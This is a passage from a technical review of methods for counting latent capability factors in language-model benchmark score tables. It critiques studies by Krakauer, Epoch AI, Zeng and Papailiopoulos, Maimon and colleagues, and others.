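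Krakauer tried to separate time from ability using 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. The main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all of five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, the programming test HumanEval and the science test GPQA Diamond. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed what was left. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in each benchmark. After its removal, the first component still accounted for 77%, and the average correlation was 0.71. (Krakauer compares this with 0.82, which is the average for a different set of eight benchmarks. A first component of 90% implies about 0.87 for these five.)

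In our example, removing the effect of the year would reduce the correlation to zero. Krakauer's result is therefore good evidence that the benchmarks share something besides time. But a straight line may not remove all of the trend. If scores on every benchmark rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, they would all depart from their lines at the same dates, and the departures would correlate. Models released at the same time also differ in size, which affects scores on all the benchmarks.

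Krakauer also analysed shorter periods and found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer interprets this as a real decline in the general factor as developers began to specialise. We think the evidence is weak. The earlier period was about twice as long, so it may include more of the time trend. Seven models are also too few for precise estimates, since a correlation of 0.9 estimated from that many has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.99. For the period after September 2024, Krakauer had only four models with complete data and calls the apparent second factor suggestive.

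### "Claudiness"

The second factor can also reflect which developer made a model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what remains in benchmark scores after the main dimension. Epoch AI kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and took each model's best score across its reasoning settings. It filled in missing scores using the five nearest neighbours, giving closer ones more weight, and then applied principal component analysis.

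The first component accounted for about half the variation, and all its weights were positive. Epoch AI judged the others by comparing them with components from random data of the same shape. The second was borderline, and the rest were consistent with noise.

The second component has positive weights for tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as those that involve using a computer (OSWorld), doing office work (The Agent Company) or playing the factory-building game Factorio. It has negative weights for two vision tests and for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

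The component may reflect different abilities, since using a computer differs from interpreting a video, but Epoch AI prefers to explain it as a training choice. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics, where it had not made a similar investment. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence that developers have to work on different abilities separately, and that the general dimension exists partly because they work on all of them at once.

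The component could also mostly reflect which company made the model. The top five models are successive releases by one company, so they are not five independent examples of a model that is good at agentic tasks and bad at vision. The method for filling in missing scores may have made this worse. A Claude model's nearest neighbours are likely to include other Claude models, and copying their scores makes Claude models look more alike than the real scores do.

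These interpretations are hard to separate when each developer makes its own training choices. The analyst could repeat the analysis without the Claude models. If agentic tasks and vision still separated the remaining models, the component would look more like a difference in abilities that any developer's models can have. If the component disappeared, it would depend on Claude, though Claude could still have a real strength that no other family shares.

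### Tests that overlap

Two scores are locally dependent if they stay correlated after accounting for the factors. The way tests are built or graded often causes this. Near-duplicate items test the same knowledge twice, and benchmarks can share source questions, as MMLU and MMLU-Pro do. If several tests use the same automated judge and it is biased toward long answers, models that write at length will score higher on all of them.

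Such dependence is often just another factor. Hardy and colleagues show this with an unmeasured trait, such as how well a model follows the required answer format. If model i has trait value z_i, and b_j is the effect of the trait on test j per unit, the trait adds b_j z_i to the score. This has the same form as a loading times a factor value, so a criterion that counts factors will count the trait if its effect is strong enough. The factor is real, since it helped produce the scores, but it isn't an ability the tests were meant to measure.

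In the 84 by 133 benchmark table with every cell filled, JIC counts overlap among tests as a factor when the number of affected tests times the squared loading is at least 4. Two near-duplicates with loadings of 1 fall short of this threshold, but five versions of the same test meet it. A judge's preference that affects 30 benchmarks also meets it, even with a loading of only 0.4.

Hardy and colleagues tested the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard for local dependence using confirmatory factor analysis, which restricts the loadings in advance. The benchmarks have more than 20,000 items in total, so the researchers repeatedly drew small random sets of items and fitted six structures to each set, including one with a single general factor and one with an unrelated factor for each benchmark. They preferred a bifactor structure, in which every item depends on a general factor and on a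 factor for its benchmark.

Pairs of items stayed correlated under all six structures. When Hardy and colleagues reassigned items to benchmarks at random and refitted the structures, a standard fit index for the bifactor structure, where 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.84 to 0.80. What the items share beyond general ability therefore depends only partly on their benchmark. The benchmark-specific factors may reflect answer formats, inherited errors or skills that several benchmarks require.

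Their results also give a reason for caution about information criteria. The most flexible structure they tested also has seven factors but lets the benchmark-specific ones correlate. AIC and BIC both ranked it first in every set of items, but it predicted scores left out of the fit much worse than the plain bifactor structure did. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the bifactor structure gave the right one the higher predicted probability of being correct 95% of the time, compared with 77% for the flexible structure. Both structures that let benchmark factors correlate freely predicted badly, so part of the gap may come from how the analysis estimated factor values. But we would also expect criteria that treat thousands of related submissions as independent to favour complex structures.

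### Remedies and what they discard

The simplest remedy for related models is to keep one model per family. This removes the shared errors, but also any information about differences within families, such as the effects of fine-tuning. It also makes real factors harder to detect. With 20 models instead of 200, and many more items than models, a factor has to lower the deviance per cell by almost six times as much for JIC to include it.

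Analysts also have to decide what counts as a family. For their rankings, Zheng and Yang kept one model for each combination of owner and family, which left between 204 and 673 models per benchmark. These models came from only five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. Keeping only one model from each family would leave five rows. As a check, they also removed models whose names indicated merging, distillation or similar changes. Their findings about rankings barely changed, but they kept the number of dimensions fixed, so the check doesn't show whether removing related models would reduce the number of dimensions.

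Holding out whole families keeps more of the data. The analyst fits the factors to some families and checks whether they help predict scores in the others. A quirk inherited by Llama models shouldn't help predict Qwen models' scores, so this method should reject it. But the method can also reject a real ability that varies only among Llama models. It requires enough families to hold some out, and the analyst has to drop merged models with parents on both sides of the split.

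Other methods keep all the rows and model the relationships among them. Hardy and colleagues add an effect for each contributor, defined by the uploading account and whether the model is still available. Contributors accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, compared with 4% for architecture. This correction can remove real differences in ability, because contributors' scores may differ because some are better at training models. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) instead controls for the base model, which it treats as a common cause of scores on different benchmarks. A simple way to do this is to subtract each family's average score on each test. The remaining factors describe how models with the same base differ, and any ability that varies only between bases disappears.

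For time, the analyst can include the release date in the factor model as a known quantity:

m_ij = d_j + b_j t_i + A_j·F_i

Here t_i is the model's release date and b_j is the test's trend. The criterion then counts only the factors needed in addition to time. If general ability improved over the years, removing the trend also removes some of the variation in general ability. Restricting the table to models from a single year avoids assuming a linear trend, but leaves fewer models, which also differ less from one another.

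Overlapping tests are easier to fix. The analyst can average near-duplicates into one column or delete all but one. The analyst can also regrade some answers with a different judge to see whether a factor still appears. But merging tests makes it harder to detect a narrow ability that only those tests measure. Two tests of biological knowledge may correlate because they reuse the same questions or because they measure the same hazardous knowledge with different questions. The scores look the same in both cases, so someone has to read the questions before merging.

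## Other ways to count factors

Most studies of AI batteries count factors without JIC. Some compare the components of the score table with those of random data, and others test how well models with different numbers of factors predict held-out scores. These methods estimate different quantities, so they can give different counts for the same table without any of them being wrong.

### Parallel analysis

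Parallel analysis keeps a component only if it is larger than the corresponding component of data with no factors. It uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix between tests. Each eigenvalue is the variance of one component, on a scale where every test has a variance of one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real table and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Make a table with no factors, either by drawing random numbers or by shuffling each test's column separately. Shuffling keeps each test's scores but breaks the links between tests.
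3. Calculate the eigenvalues of the new table, then repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 100 times.
4. For each position in the order, find the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues.
5. Count the real eigenvalues from the largest down, stopping at the first that doesn't exceed its threshold.

Here is an invented example for 100 models and 25 tests, with approximate random thresholds.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
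|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real eigenvalue | 9.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 95th percentile of random eigenvalues | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Parallel analysis finds two factors. An older rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every eigenvalue above 1 and would count at least four.

With few models, chance alone produces large components. Krakauer's two shorter periods each cover seven models and five benchmarks. In pure noise of that size, the first component accounts for nearly half of the variation on average, so only a very strong factor can be distinguished from noise.

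The opposite happens when items far outnumber models. For a table of 47 models and 12,257 items, the size of the MMLU-Pro table that Sha and Zhao used, random data have 46 components that each account for about 1.9% to 2.4% of the variation. Parallel analysis would therefore count a component slightly above 2.4% as a factor, even if no ability produced it. By our rough calculation, two models whose errors correlated at 0.15 would produce such a component in a table that otherwise contained only random error. JIC would not count it, because its penalty is much further above the noise. Shuffling also treats the models as unrelated, so parallel analysis tends to count the shared errors of model families as factors.

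A dominant general factor causes the reverse error, a count that is too low. Suppose it accounts for 75% of the variation in the 25-test example. The other components then share a total variance of 6.25, but the random tables still have a total of 25, so the second threshold stays at about 2.1. To be counted, a second factor would have to account for about a third of the remaining variance. The analyst can reduce this problem by removing the first factor and repeating the analysis on the residuals.

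Filling gaps in the data can create false factors, so the random tables used for comparison should have the same gaps, filled in the same way.

Sha and Zhao applied the shuffling version to BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, using 153 models and 1,140 tasks. Eight components exceeded the 95th percentile of 100 shuffled tables. The first was 12 times its threshold, but the eighth was only 3% above its own. The same test found four to six components in SWE-bench Verified and one in BFCL, the function-calling leaderboard.

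They then split the BigCodeBench models in half at random 50 times and compared the components from the two halves. The first component had an average correlation of 0.86 and the second 0.69, and the rest were below 0.5. A component can therefore be larger than expected by chance and still fail to replicate in a sample of about 76 models.

This check may be too strict for the smaller components, several of which account for between 1% and 2% of the variation. When two components are nearly equal in size, they can mix differently in each half even if they span the same plane. Lee (2025), in *Latent Variable Modelling and Statistical Analysis for High-Dimensional Data*, avoids this by comparing the whole space spanned by the loadings. The method splits the data in two, fits K factors to each part and measures the angle between the two spaces. A large angle means at least one of the K factors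 is unstable. Lee proves that criteria based on this angle are consistent for linear factor models, under weaker conditions on how the table grows than existing methods require.

### Predicting hidden scores

Cross-validation selects the number of factors, K, that best predicts scores left out of the fit. The analyst hides some scores, fits a model with each K to the rest, and compares the predictions with the hidden scores. After repeating this with different scores hidden, the analyst selects the K with the lowest average error. A common variant is the one-standard-error rule, which Zheng and Yang used. It selects a smaller K if its error is nearly as low.

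The estimated number of factors depends on which data the analyst holds out. Suppose ten fine-tunes of one Llama model share a set of wrong answers unrelated to ability.

- If the analyst hides single cells, a factor for this quirk helps to predict them. The model's other answers show that it has the quirk, and its relatives' answers show what the quirk does to the hidden question.
- If the analyst hides a whole model, its relatives still reveal the quirk. But the analyst has to estimate the hidden model's factor values from somewhere, usually by revealing half of its scores. With less information per model, small factors are harder to use.
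- If the analyst hides all ten models, the extra factor doesn't help.

Hiding families therefore tends to favour a smaller K than hiding cells. An evaluator who wants to fill gaps for models already in the table should hide cells, and one who wants to predict scores for a new model family should hide families.

Even without related models, the best K for prediction can be lower than the true K, because badly estimated factors add error. In the complete 84 by 133 benchmark table, a factor begins to stand out from noise at a strength of about 106. We calculate from standard random-matrix formulas, assuming equal error variances, that including the factor improves the estimated scores only when its strength is above about 320. A factor with a strength between these values is real and detectable, but leaving it out gives better predictions.

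With only a random 23.3% of the cells filled, both thresholds roughly quadruple. A factor with a loading of 1 would then have to affect about 16 of the 133 benchmarks before it improved the predictions. So even if two factors predict best in a table this sparse, there may be several more. These figures assume that each factor is estimated without shrinkage. Shrinking weak factors towards zero lowers the thresholds, so regularised fits can favour a larger K.

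Cross-validation works when some scores are missing, because it needs only the scores that exist. But it tests predictions only for the kinds of model-benchmark pairs that tend to have scores. If nobody runs old models on new benchmarks, cross-validation can't measure how well the factors predict those results.

### Eigenvalue thresholds and MATE

Random matrix theory can give a formula for the thresholds that parallel analysis finds by simulation. Suppose the scores of N models on J tests are only random error with variance σ². Every eigenvalue of the tests' true covariance matrix is then σ². In the covariance matrix estimated from the scores, chance correlations make some eigenvalues larger than σ² and others smaller. In a large table of scores, the nonzero eigenvalues spread over the range from σ²(1 − √γ)² to σ²(1 + √γ)², where γ = J/N, and the top of this range is called the noise edge.

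With 400 models, 100 tests and σ² = 1, γ is 0.25 and the noise edge is 2.25. A factor stands out only if its true eigenvalue λ is above 1 + √γ, which is 1.5. Its estimated eigenvalue is then about

λ + γλ/(λ − 1)

A factor with λ = 2 has an estimated eigenvalue of 2.5, which is above the edge. A factor with λ = 1.4 is also real, but its estimated eigenvalue is at the edge, so the analyst can't distinguish it from noise.

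Gaps move the edge. Zeng and colleagues account for this in their 2026 method, the missingness-adaptive thresholding estimator (MATE), which works as follows when all tests have the same error variance:

1. Put zeros in the empty cells of a centred table and calculate the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix.
2. Estimate the error variance and each test's fill rate.
3. Calculate the noise edge for a table with those fill rates. If every test has the same fill rate p, the edge is pσ²(1 + √γ)². If the rates differ, find the edge numerically.
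4. Simulate 500 tables of pure noise with the same fill rates, and use the spread of their largest eigenvalues to set a small safety margin.
5. Count the eigenvalues above the edge plus the margin.

Replacing missing scores with zeros shrinks the eigenvalues, but it also shrinks the edge, so the method doesn't need to predict those scores. When tests have unequal error variances, MATE assumes the variances follow a gamma distribution, estimates that distribution from the smaller eigenvalues, and takes the threshold from simulated noise.

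Zeng and colleagues prove that MATE finds the number of identifiable factors, meaning those whose eigenvalues are above the edge given the gaps. This can be fewer than the true number. In their example where uneven gaps hid the third factor, that factor's eigenvalue was 2.4 with complete data, against a threshold of 1.5. The gaps reduced the eigenvalue to 0.96 but the threshold only to 1.22.

The proofs assume that the factors and errors are normally distributed, that N and J grow in proportion, and that the number of factors stays fixed. Cells must also be missing completely at random, so a gap can't depend on any score or factor value. Each theorem allows fill rates to differ either between tests or between models, but not both.

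They also conclude that gaps spread evenly over the table don't change which factors are identifiable. We doubt that this applies to most factors of interest. Their derivation uses a diagonal covariance matrix, in which the tests are uncorrelated and each factor affects a single test. A factor that affects many tests shows up in the covariances between them. If the fill rate is p, a model has scores on both tests in a pair with probability p², so the covariances are multiplied by p² but the noise only by p. The factor's strength relative to the noise is therefore proportional to the fill rate.

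The simulations also suggest that even gaps matter. The table shows the average number of factors found in 500 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 variables, 500 observations and five fairly weak factors. The cross-validation method hid random cells.

| Cells filled | MATE | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 90% | 5.01 | 2.93 |
| 70% | 4.75 | 2.03 |
| 50% | 4.37 | 1.07 |
| 30% | 3.56 | 1.00 |

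MATE did much better, but cross-validation may have found the right number of factors for prediction, since weak factors can be detectable without improving predictions. A version of Bai and Ng's PCp1 adapted to missing data found only one factor in these tables, even when they were complete. The comparison did not include JIC, but its penalty for a complete table of this shape is about 70% of PCp1's, so it would probably also miss some of the five factors.

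Unequal error variances made the factors harder to count. In tables of the same size with three factors, MATE's estimate averaged 3.08 with complete data and 2.52 when three groups of variables had fill rates of 80%, 60% and 40%.

Another simulation shows how much the method of filling in missing values can affect the estimated number of factors. It had 250 variables, 500 observations and five factors, and half the variables were missing 50% of their values. With complete data, a rule based on a large drop between successive eigenvalues gave an average estimate of 4.98 factors. The average was 1.92 when the gaps were filled with zeros and 8.00, the maximum allowed, when they were filled by an iterative factor-based method. MATE, applied to the incomplete table, gave an average of 5.06.

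Public AI scores meet few of MATE's assumptions. Right-or-wrong answers aren't normally distributed, popular models have fewer missing scores than obscure ones, and related models share errors. The smallest table in the simulations was 250 by 250, several times larger than the 84 by 133 benchmark table. MATE is better suited to a large set of continuous scores in which the evaluator skipped cells at random to save money.

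### The participation ratio

The participation ratio, which Sha and Zhao call effective dimensionality, measures how evenly the variation is spread over components. Its formula is simplest in terms of w_k, the k-th component's share of the variation:

participation ratio = 1 / Σ w_k²

If two components each account for half of the variation, the ratio is 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2. If K components have equal shares, the ratio is K. It equals the number of factors only when the shares are equal.

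Suppose a table without random error has ten factors, one accounting for 82% of the variation and the other nine for 2% each. The ratio is 1/(0.82² + 9 × 0.02²) = 1.48, lower than for two equal factors. Random error raises the ratio. For pure noise, it is about NJ/(N + J), which is 106 for a table of 134 models by 500 items, even though the table has no factors. The SWE-bench Verified table of that size has a ratio of 7.9, which shows that its scores are far from random, but not that they depend on eight abilities.

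For BigCodeBench, the ratio was 28.9, while eight components passed the shuffling test. Part of the excess comes from scoring answers only as right or wrong. Sha and Zhao estimate that correcting for this roughly halves the ratio. The ratio also can't exceed the number of rows or columns in the table, whichever is smaller, so it depends on how many models the analyst includes. Reducing the BigCodeBench sample from 153 models to 10 lowered the ratio from 29 to 7.

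Sha and Zhao say that coarse scores can inflate apparent dimensionality up to fivefold. The figure comes from BFCL, where the second component's share of the variation was five times as large for category averages as for single questions. The fivefold figure therefore compares the size of one component, not the number of factors.

Coarse scores can also make a battery look simpler. On MMLU-Pro, the participation ratio was 6.8 for single questions but only 1.1 for the averages of its 14 subjects. Averaging many questions cancels most of the random error in single answers, which otherwise spreads the variation over many components. In BFCL, averaging probably had a second effect. It gives every category equal weight regardless of size, so a few unusual categories, such as the one of the 20 that correlates negatively with most of the others, can make up a large component. Participation ratios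 from different studies are therefore comparable only if the scores are equally fine-grained.

### Bayesian selection and a comparison of criteria

The usual Bayesian approach fits a separate model for each K, but Zhou and colleagues developed a method that estimates K in a single run. It starts with more factors than it should need and gives each factor a higher prior probability of being inactive than the one before it. An inactive factor has loadings close to zero. A sampling algorithm repeatedly updates the loadings, the factor values and the set of active factors. It removes inactive factors, and adds one when all the available factors are active. The estimate of K is the most common number of active factors in the samples left after discarding the early ones.

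The tests used simulated answers to rating-scale questions, with 25 complete datasets for each setting. The method always found the correct number of factors when there were two. With three, it was correct in 72% of the datasets with 200 people and 40 items, and in at least 96% of the larger datasets. It was much less accurate with four, as the table shows.

| People | 40 items | 60 items | 80 items | 100 items |
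|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 32% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 28% | 56% | 72% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 80% | 92% | 96% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to shrinkage towards a simpler model when each factor has only about ten items. Adding people helped less than adding items. Accuracy was 16% with 200 people and 40 items. It rose to 36% with 1,000 people and the same 40 items, and to 64% with 100 items and the same 200 people.

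They also applied the method to 3,000 people's answers to a 300-item personality questionnaire designed to measure five traits. It selected five factors in 24 of 25 runs from different random starting points and three in the other, so a single run is not enough.

Researchers compared their adaptive method with AIC, BIC, cross-validation and two Bayesian criteria on data with three true factors. The Bayesian criteria, the deviance information criterion (DIC) and the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), estimate the effective number of parameters from the posterior distribution instead of counting them. The adaptive method was the most stable. DIC and cross-validation tended to select too many factors, as did WAIC, especially in small samples. BIC selected too few when there were few people. The one-standard-error rule partly corrected cross-validation, and AIC did reasonably well.

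AIC's good result depends on the study's decision to count every person's factor values as parameters, which made AIC's penalty per factor 2(N + J). This is never smaller than our estimate of the noise gain, (√N + √J)², and equals it when N = J. With 200 people and 40 items, AIC's penalty was 480 and the estimated noise gain was 419. BIC's penalty was 2,157, nearly three times the 738 that JIC would have used, which helps to explain why BIC missed factors. These results don't apply to an AIC or BIC based on the marginal likelihood.

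Cross-validation selected too many factors in the study by Zhou and colleagues but too few in the simulations by Zeng and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues held out whole people instead of individual cells, and their Bayesian fits pulled unneeded loadings towards zero. An extra factor then does little harm to the predictions, so cross-validation can easily select it by chance. In the simulations by Zeng and colleagues, the factors were weak, and estimating them added more error than it removed. The direction of cross-validation's bias therefore depends on the data and the fitting method.

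The table compares the methods, with JIC for reference.

| Method | What it estimates | Tolerance of gaps | Known or likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| JIC | Factors that generated the scores | Allows gaps that depend on the factors | Too many in small or sparse square tables; misses narrow factors |
| Parallel analysis | Components larger than chance | Needs complete data, or random tables with matching gaps | Too many with related models; too few after a dominant factor |
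| Comparing split halves | Factors that replicate | Depends on how the analyst fits each half | Can miss weak factors, because each half has fewer models |
| Hiding cells | Best K for filling gaps | Good, but tests only cells like the filled ones | Too few if factors are weak; includes family quirks |
| Hiding models | Best K for new models like those in the table | Needs enough scores for each hidden model | Too many in the simulations by Zhou and colleagues |
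| Hiding families | Best K for new families | Needs enough scores and many families | Misses abilities that vary within only one family |
| MATE | Factors above the noise edge | Allows random gaps at different rates | Too few in sparse tables; probably too many with correlated errors |
| Participation ratio | Evenness of the variation | Needs complete or filled data | Too low with a dominant factor; too high with noisy or right-or-wrong items |
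| DIC and WAIC | Best K for prediction | Tested here only on complete data | Too many, especially WAIC in small samples |
| Adaptive Bayesian method | Most probable number of active factors | Tested only on complete data | Too few when each factor has few items |

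## What capability batteries have shown

Studies that compare whole benchmarks have reported between one and eight factors. Most find that a general factor accounts for the bulk of the variation, but they differ in how many smaller factors they add.

Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of language tests. They found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 12 benchmarks. They found a single general factor, which accounted for 85% of the variation, according to a summary by Zeng and Papailiopoulos.

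These early results conflict less than they seem to. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* reports that the three HELM factors are related to one another and all rise with model size. If they correlated at 0.7, a single component would account for 80% of their combined variation. Analysts could then report one factor or three, depending on whether they wanted the largest factor or the number needed to explain the scores. The HELM study also had only 29 models, and with that few, a measured correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.85.

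Later studies also disagree on the number of factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) kept eight in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, while other recent work has kept one, two or four.

| Study | Models × tests | Scores | Method | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 × 27 | HELM task scores | Factor analysis | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 × 12 | Benchmark scores | Factor analysis | 1 |
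| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 × 10 | Benchmark scores | Factor analysis | 1 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 × 44, complete | Task scores, averaged over three prompts | Eigenvalues above 1, and 85% of variation | 8 |
| *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* | 285 × 12, about two-thirds full | Benchmark averages | AIC, then judgement | 4 (AIC lowest at 6) |
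| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 × 133, 23% full | Published scores from many sources | Error on hidden scores | 2 |

The last three studies all looked for more than one factor, but none used a criterion whose proof applies to the study's own table.

### Four skills or six

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* sorts its 285 models into 170 families. It treats a model's skills as the sum of its family's strengths and the effects of its size and training data:

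θ_i = α_l + βᵀx_i

Here θ_i is model i's list of K skills, and α_l is the list of strengths shared by all the models in family l. The list x_i contains the logarithms of the model's parameter count and number of training tokens, and the product of these two logarithms. The coefficients β measure how much each of these raises each skill. Loadings connect the skills to the benchmark scores, as in an ordinary factor model. Two models from the same family with the same size and amount of training data must therefore have identical skills.

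The researchers fitted this model with every K from 1 to 12 and compared the fits by AIC. The AIC was lowest at six factors, but three of the six correlated strongly with one another. The four-factor model's AIC was almost as low, so they chose four factors as a simpler and more interpretable description.

That choice is sensible for interpretation, but no theorem supports it. The paper's proofs assume K is known and show that the estimated parameters approach the true ones as the number of families grows, with the number of benchmarks and the number of models per family fixed. They don't show that AIC finds the right K. The strong correlations don't determine K either, because correlated factors still count separately, though they are hard to tell apart with only 12 benchmarks.

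The six-factor model's AIC was only slightly lower than the four-factor model's. After allowing for rotation, the two extra factors add 21 free parameters and raise the AIC penalty by 42, so the deviance must have fallen by only slightly more than 42. With the 170 families as the sample, the BIC penalty would have risen by 108, so the four-factor model would have had the lower BIC.

This estimate assumes that the AIC calculation counted only free parameters. The paper's formula counts every entry of each matrix, including entries that rotation makes redundant, so going from four factors to six adds 50 parameters instead of 21. If the researchers used that count, the deviance fell by about 100, and a BIC that counted only free parameters would have been almost the same for four and six factors.

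The printed formula also has a scaling problem. AIC uses the total log-likelihood, but the paper defines its log-likelihood as an average over families and then adds the usual penalty of 2 per parameter. With 170 families, this is equivalent to a penalty of 340 per parameter on the ordinary scale, so six factors could beat four only if the total deviance fell by more than 7,140. The table has about 2,300 scores, so for roughly normal errors the error variance would have to shrink about 22-fold, and two extra factors are very unlikely to reduce it that much. The researchers therefore probably used the total when they calculated AIC, but anyone who applied the formula as printed would select far too few factors.

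When the researchers predicted the scores of held-out models, the average error was 7.9 points with two factors, 7.2 with three, 7.1 with four and 8.8 with five. The standard errors were 0.7 to 0.9 points, so these results don't clearly favor four factors over two or three. A simpler scaling law, with an intercept for each family and no shared skills, had a lower average error of 4.8 points.

There is better evidence that the leaderboard measures more than one skill. The table gives the estimated effects of size and training data on the four skills. Each skill is named after a benchmark that the researchers required to depend on that skill alone.

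| Skill | Effect of log size | Effect of log training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| BBH (logic and language puzzles) | 0.66 | 0.45 |

Training data matters more for mathematics, and model size matters more for common sense. The standard errors for these two skills are all below 0.09, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If a single ability determined both skills, the ratio of the data effect to the size effect would be the same for each. Fine-tuning also suggests that there is more than one ability. The chat versions of the Yi-1.5 models are clearly better at following instructions than the base versions, but they differ little in the other skills.

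The labels for the skills are less certain than the differences. The researchers refitted the model using two other sets of benchmarks to define the skills. One set replaced HellaSwag and BBH with the science tests ARC and GPQA. The overall pattern of loadings stayed similar, so the data don't favour one set of names over the others.

The number of families also overstates the independent evidence. The study counts fine-tuned models as separate families from their base models because fine-tuning has unpredictable effects. Seven successive versions of Calme, a series of Qwen2 fine-tunes, therefore enter the likelihood as seven independent families, although they probably share errors inherited from Qwen2.

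### Two factors in published scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the number of factors by hiding some of the known scores and comparing how well different numbers of factors predicted them. They made the predictions with Soft-Impute, which fills the gaps in a table, then repeatedly approximates the table with a few factors and refills the gaps from the approximation until the values settle. The median percentage error was lowest with two factors and rose with more.

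They got the same answer after a logit transformation, which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. They also tried a harder test, learning the factors from older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. Two factors again did best on the logit scale.

This is good evidence that two factors are enough to predict a typical missing score. It is weaker evidence that only two exist, partly because the median doesn't reflect large improvements in a small share of the scores. If a third factor affects a tenth of the scores, including it could make those predictions much better but the rest slightly worse, because it adds estimation error. The median error could then rise even though the factor is real. This is more likely because the table is sparse, so even a fairly broad factor may not improve the predictions.

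Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked at parts of the table that had no missing entries. In each part, the first two components accounted for over 90% of the variation.

| Benchmarks | Models | First component | First two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These tables are too small to show many dimensions. After centring, six models can differ in at most five directions, and four benchmarks allow at most four components. By our rough calculation, if each of the three smaller tables were filled with pure noise, the first two components would still account for about 60% of the variation. The observed figures are well above that, so the dominant component is real. But the remaining 4% to 9% of the variation could easily include a third factor.

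Complete tables also favour popular benchmarks, so an ability that only obscure benchmarks test would not appear in any of the four.

The BenchPress tool uses more than two quantities per model. After transforming and standardising the scores, it predicts each one as

overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + two-factor correction

The benchmark offset corresponds to the intercept in a factor model. The model offset, which is the model's average performance relative to the others, works like a factor with a loading of 1 on every benchmark, so BenchPress can use up to three factors. The evidence for two factors came from Soft-Impute, which has no separate model offset. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also used two in BenchPress, without testing whether one or three would work better alongside the offsets.

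The first Soft-Impute factor is easy to interpret as general capability. All 133 benchmarks load on it with the same sign, and its ranking of models correlates at 0.89 with their average standardised scores. Filling in missing scores with a low-rank model could partly produce this pattern, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated the check using only reported scores. In that check, 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with the factor.

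The second factor has long-context and coding benchmarks at one end, and competition mathematics and web search by AI agents at the other. Four of the five models that score highest on it are versions of Claude, so it may partly reflect one developer's training choices, like the "Claudiness" component that Epoch AI found. It may also reflect the age of the benchmarks, because the five at the mathematics and search end include two competitions held in 2026, which few older models are likely to have taken. An analyst could check for an age effect by repeating the analysis with models released in a single year.

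### Eight factors from 44 tasks

Maimon and colleagues avoided gaps by running all the tests themselves. They gave 60 models 44 tasks, with three versions of the prompt for each, and averaged the results. The models chose from fixed answers in 25 of the tasks and wrote their own in the other 19. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the written answers.

They used principal axis factoring, which separates the variation that tasks share from the variation specific to each task. It looks for loadings Λ and task-specific variances Ψ that bring

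ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

as close as possible to the correlations between tasks. Principal component analysis has no Ψ, so a task with a lot of variation of its own can dominate a component. The difference matters in practice. Apart from the strongest direction, the factors from the two methods matched only partly, although both methods used the same 60 by 44 table.

Maimon and colleagues chose eight factors by combining the Kaiser criterion, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variation. They describe the result as a balance between statistical support, robustness and interpretability, and don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

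The Kaiser criterion gives little protection against noise in a table of this size. We estimate that if 60 models had purely random scores on 44 tasks, about 18 eigenvalues would be above 1, and the eighth largest would be about 1.9. The last few of the eight factors may still be real, because the strong factors leave less variation for noise to produce large eigenvalues. But parallel analysis would have been a more demanding test, which is most important for the weakest factors. The largest loading on the factor named "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so that factor accounts for only 14% of the variation even in the task most closely tied to it.

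To check whether the factors were stable, Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the models in each of five runs. Each factor reappeared within 14 degrees of its original direction. Removing one task at a time changed the directions by at most 2.4 degrees. These results are encouraging, but each reduced dataset shares most of its data, and therefore most of its random error, with the full one. Comparing factors from two separate halves of the models would be a stricter test, though with only 30 models in each half it might also reject real factors.

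When they fitted six or seven factors instead of eight, some of the eight merged or disappeared. With nine or ten, the original eight rotated by at most 26 degrees, and the new ones seemed redundant. The eight-factor description therefore has details that the smaller ones lack, but these results don't show whether those details would appear in a new set of models.

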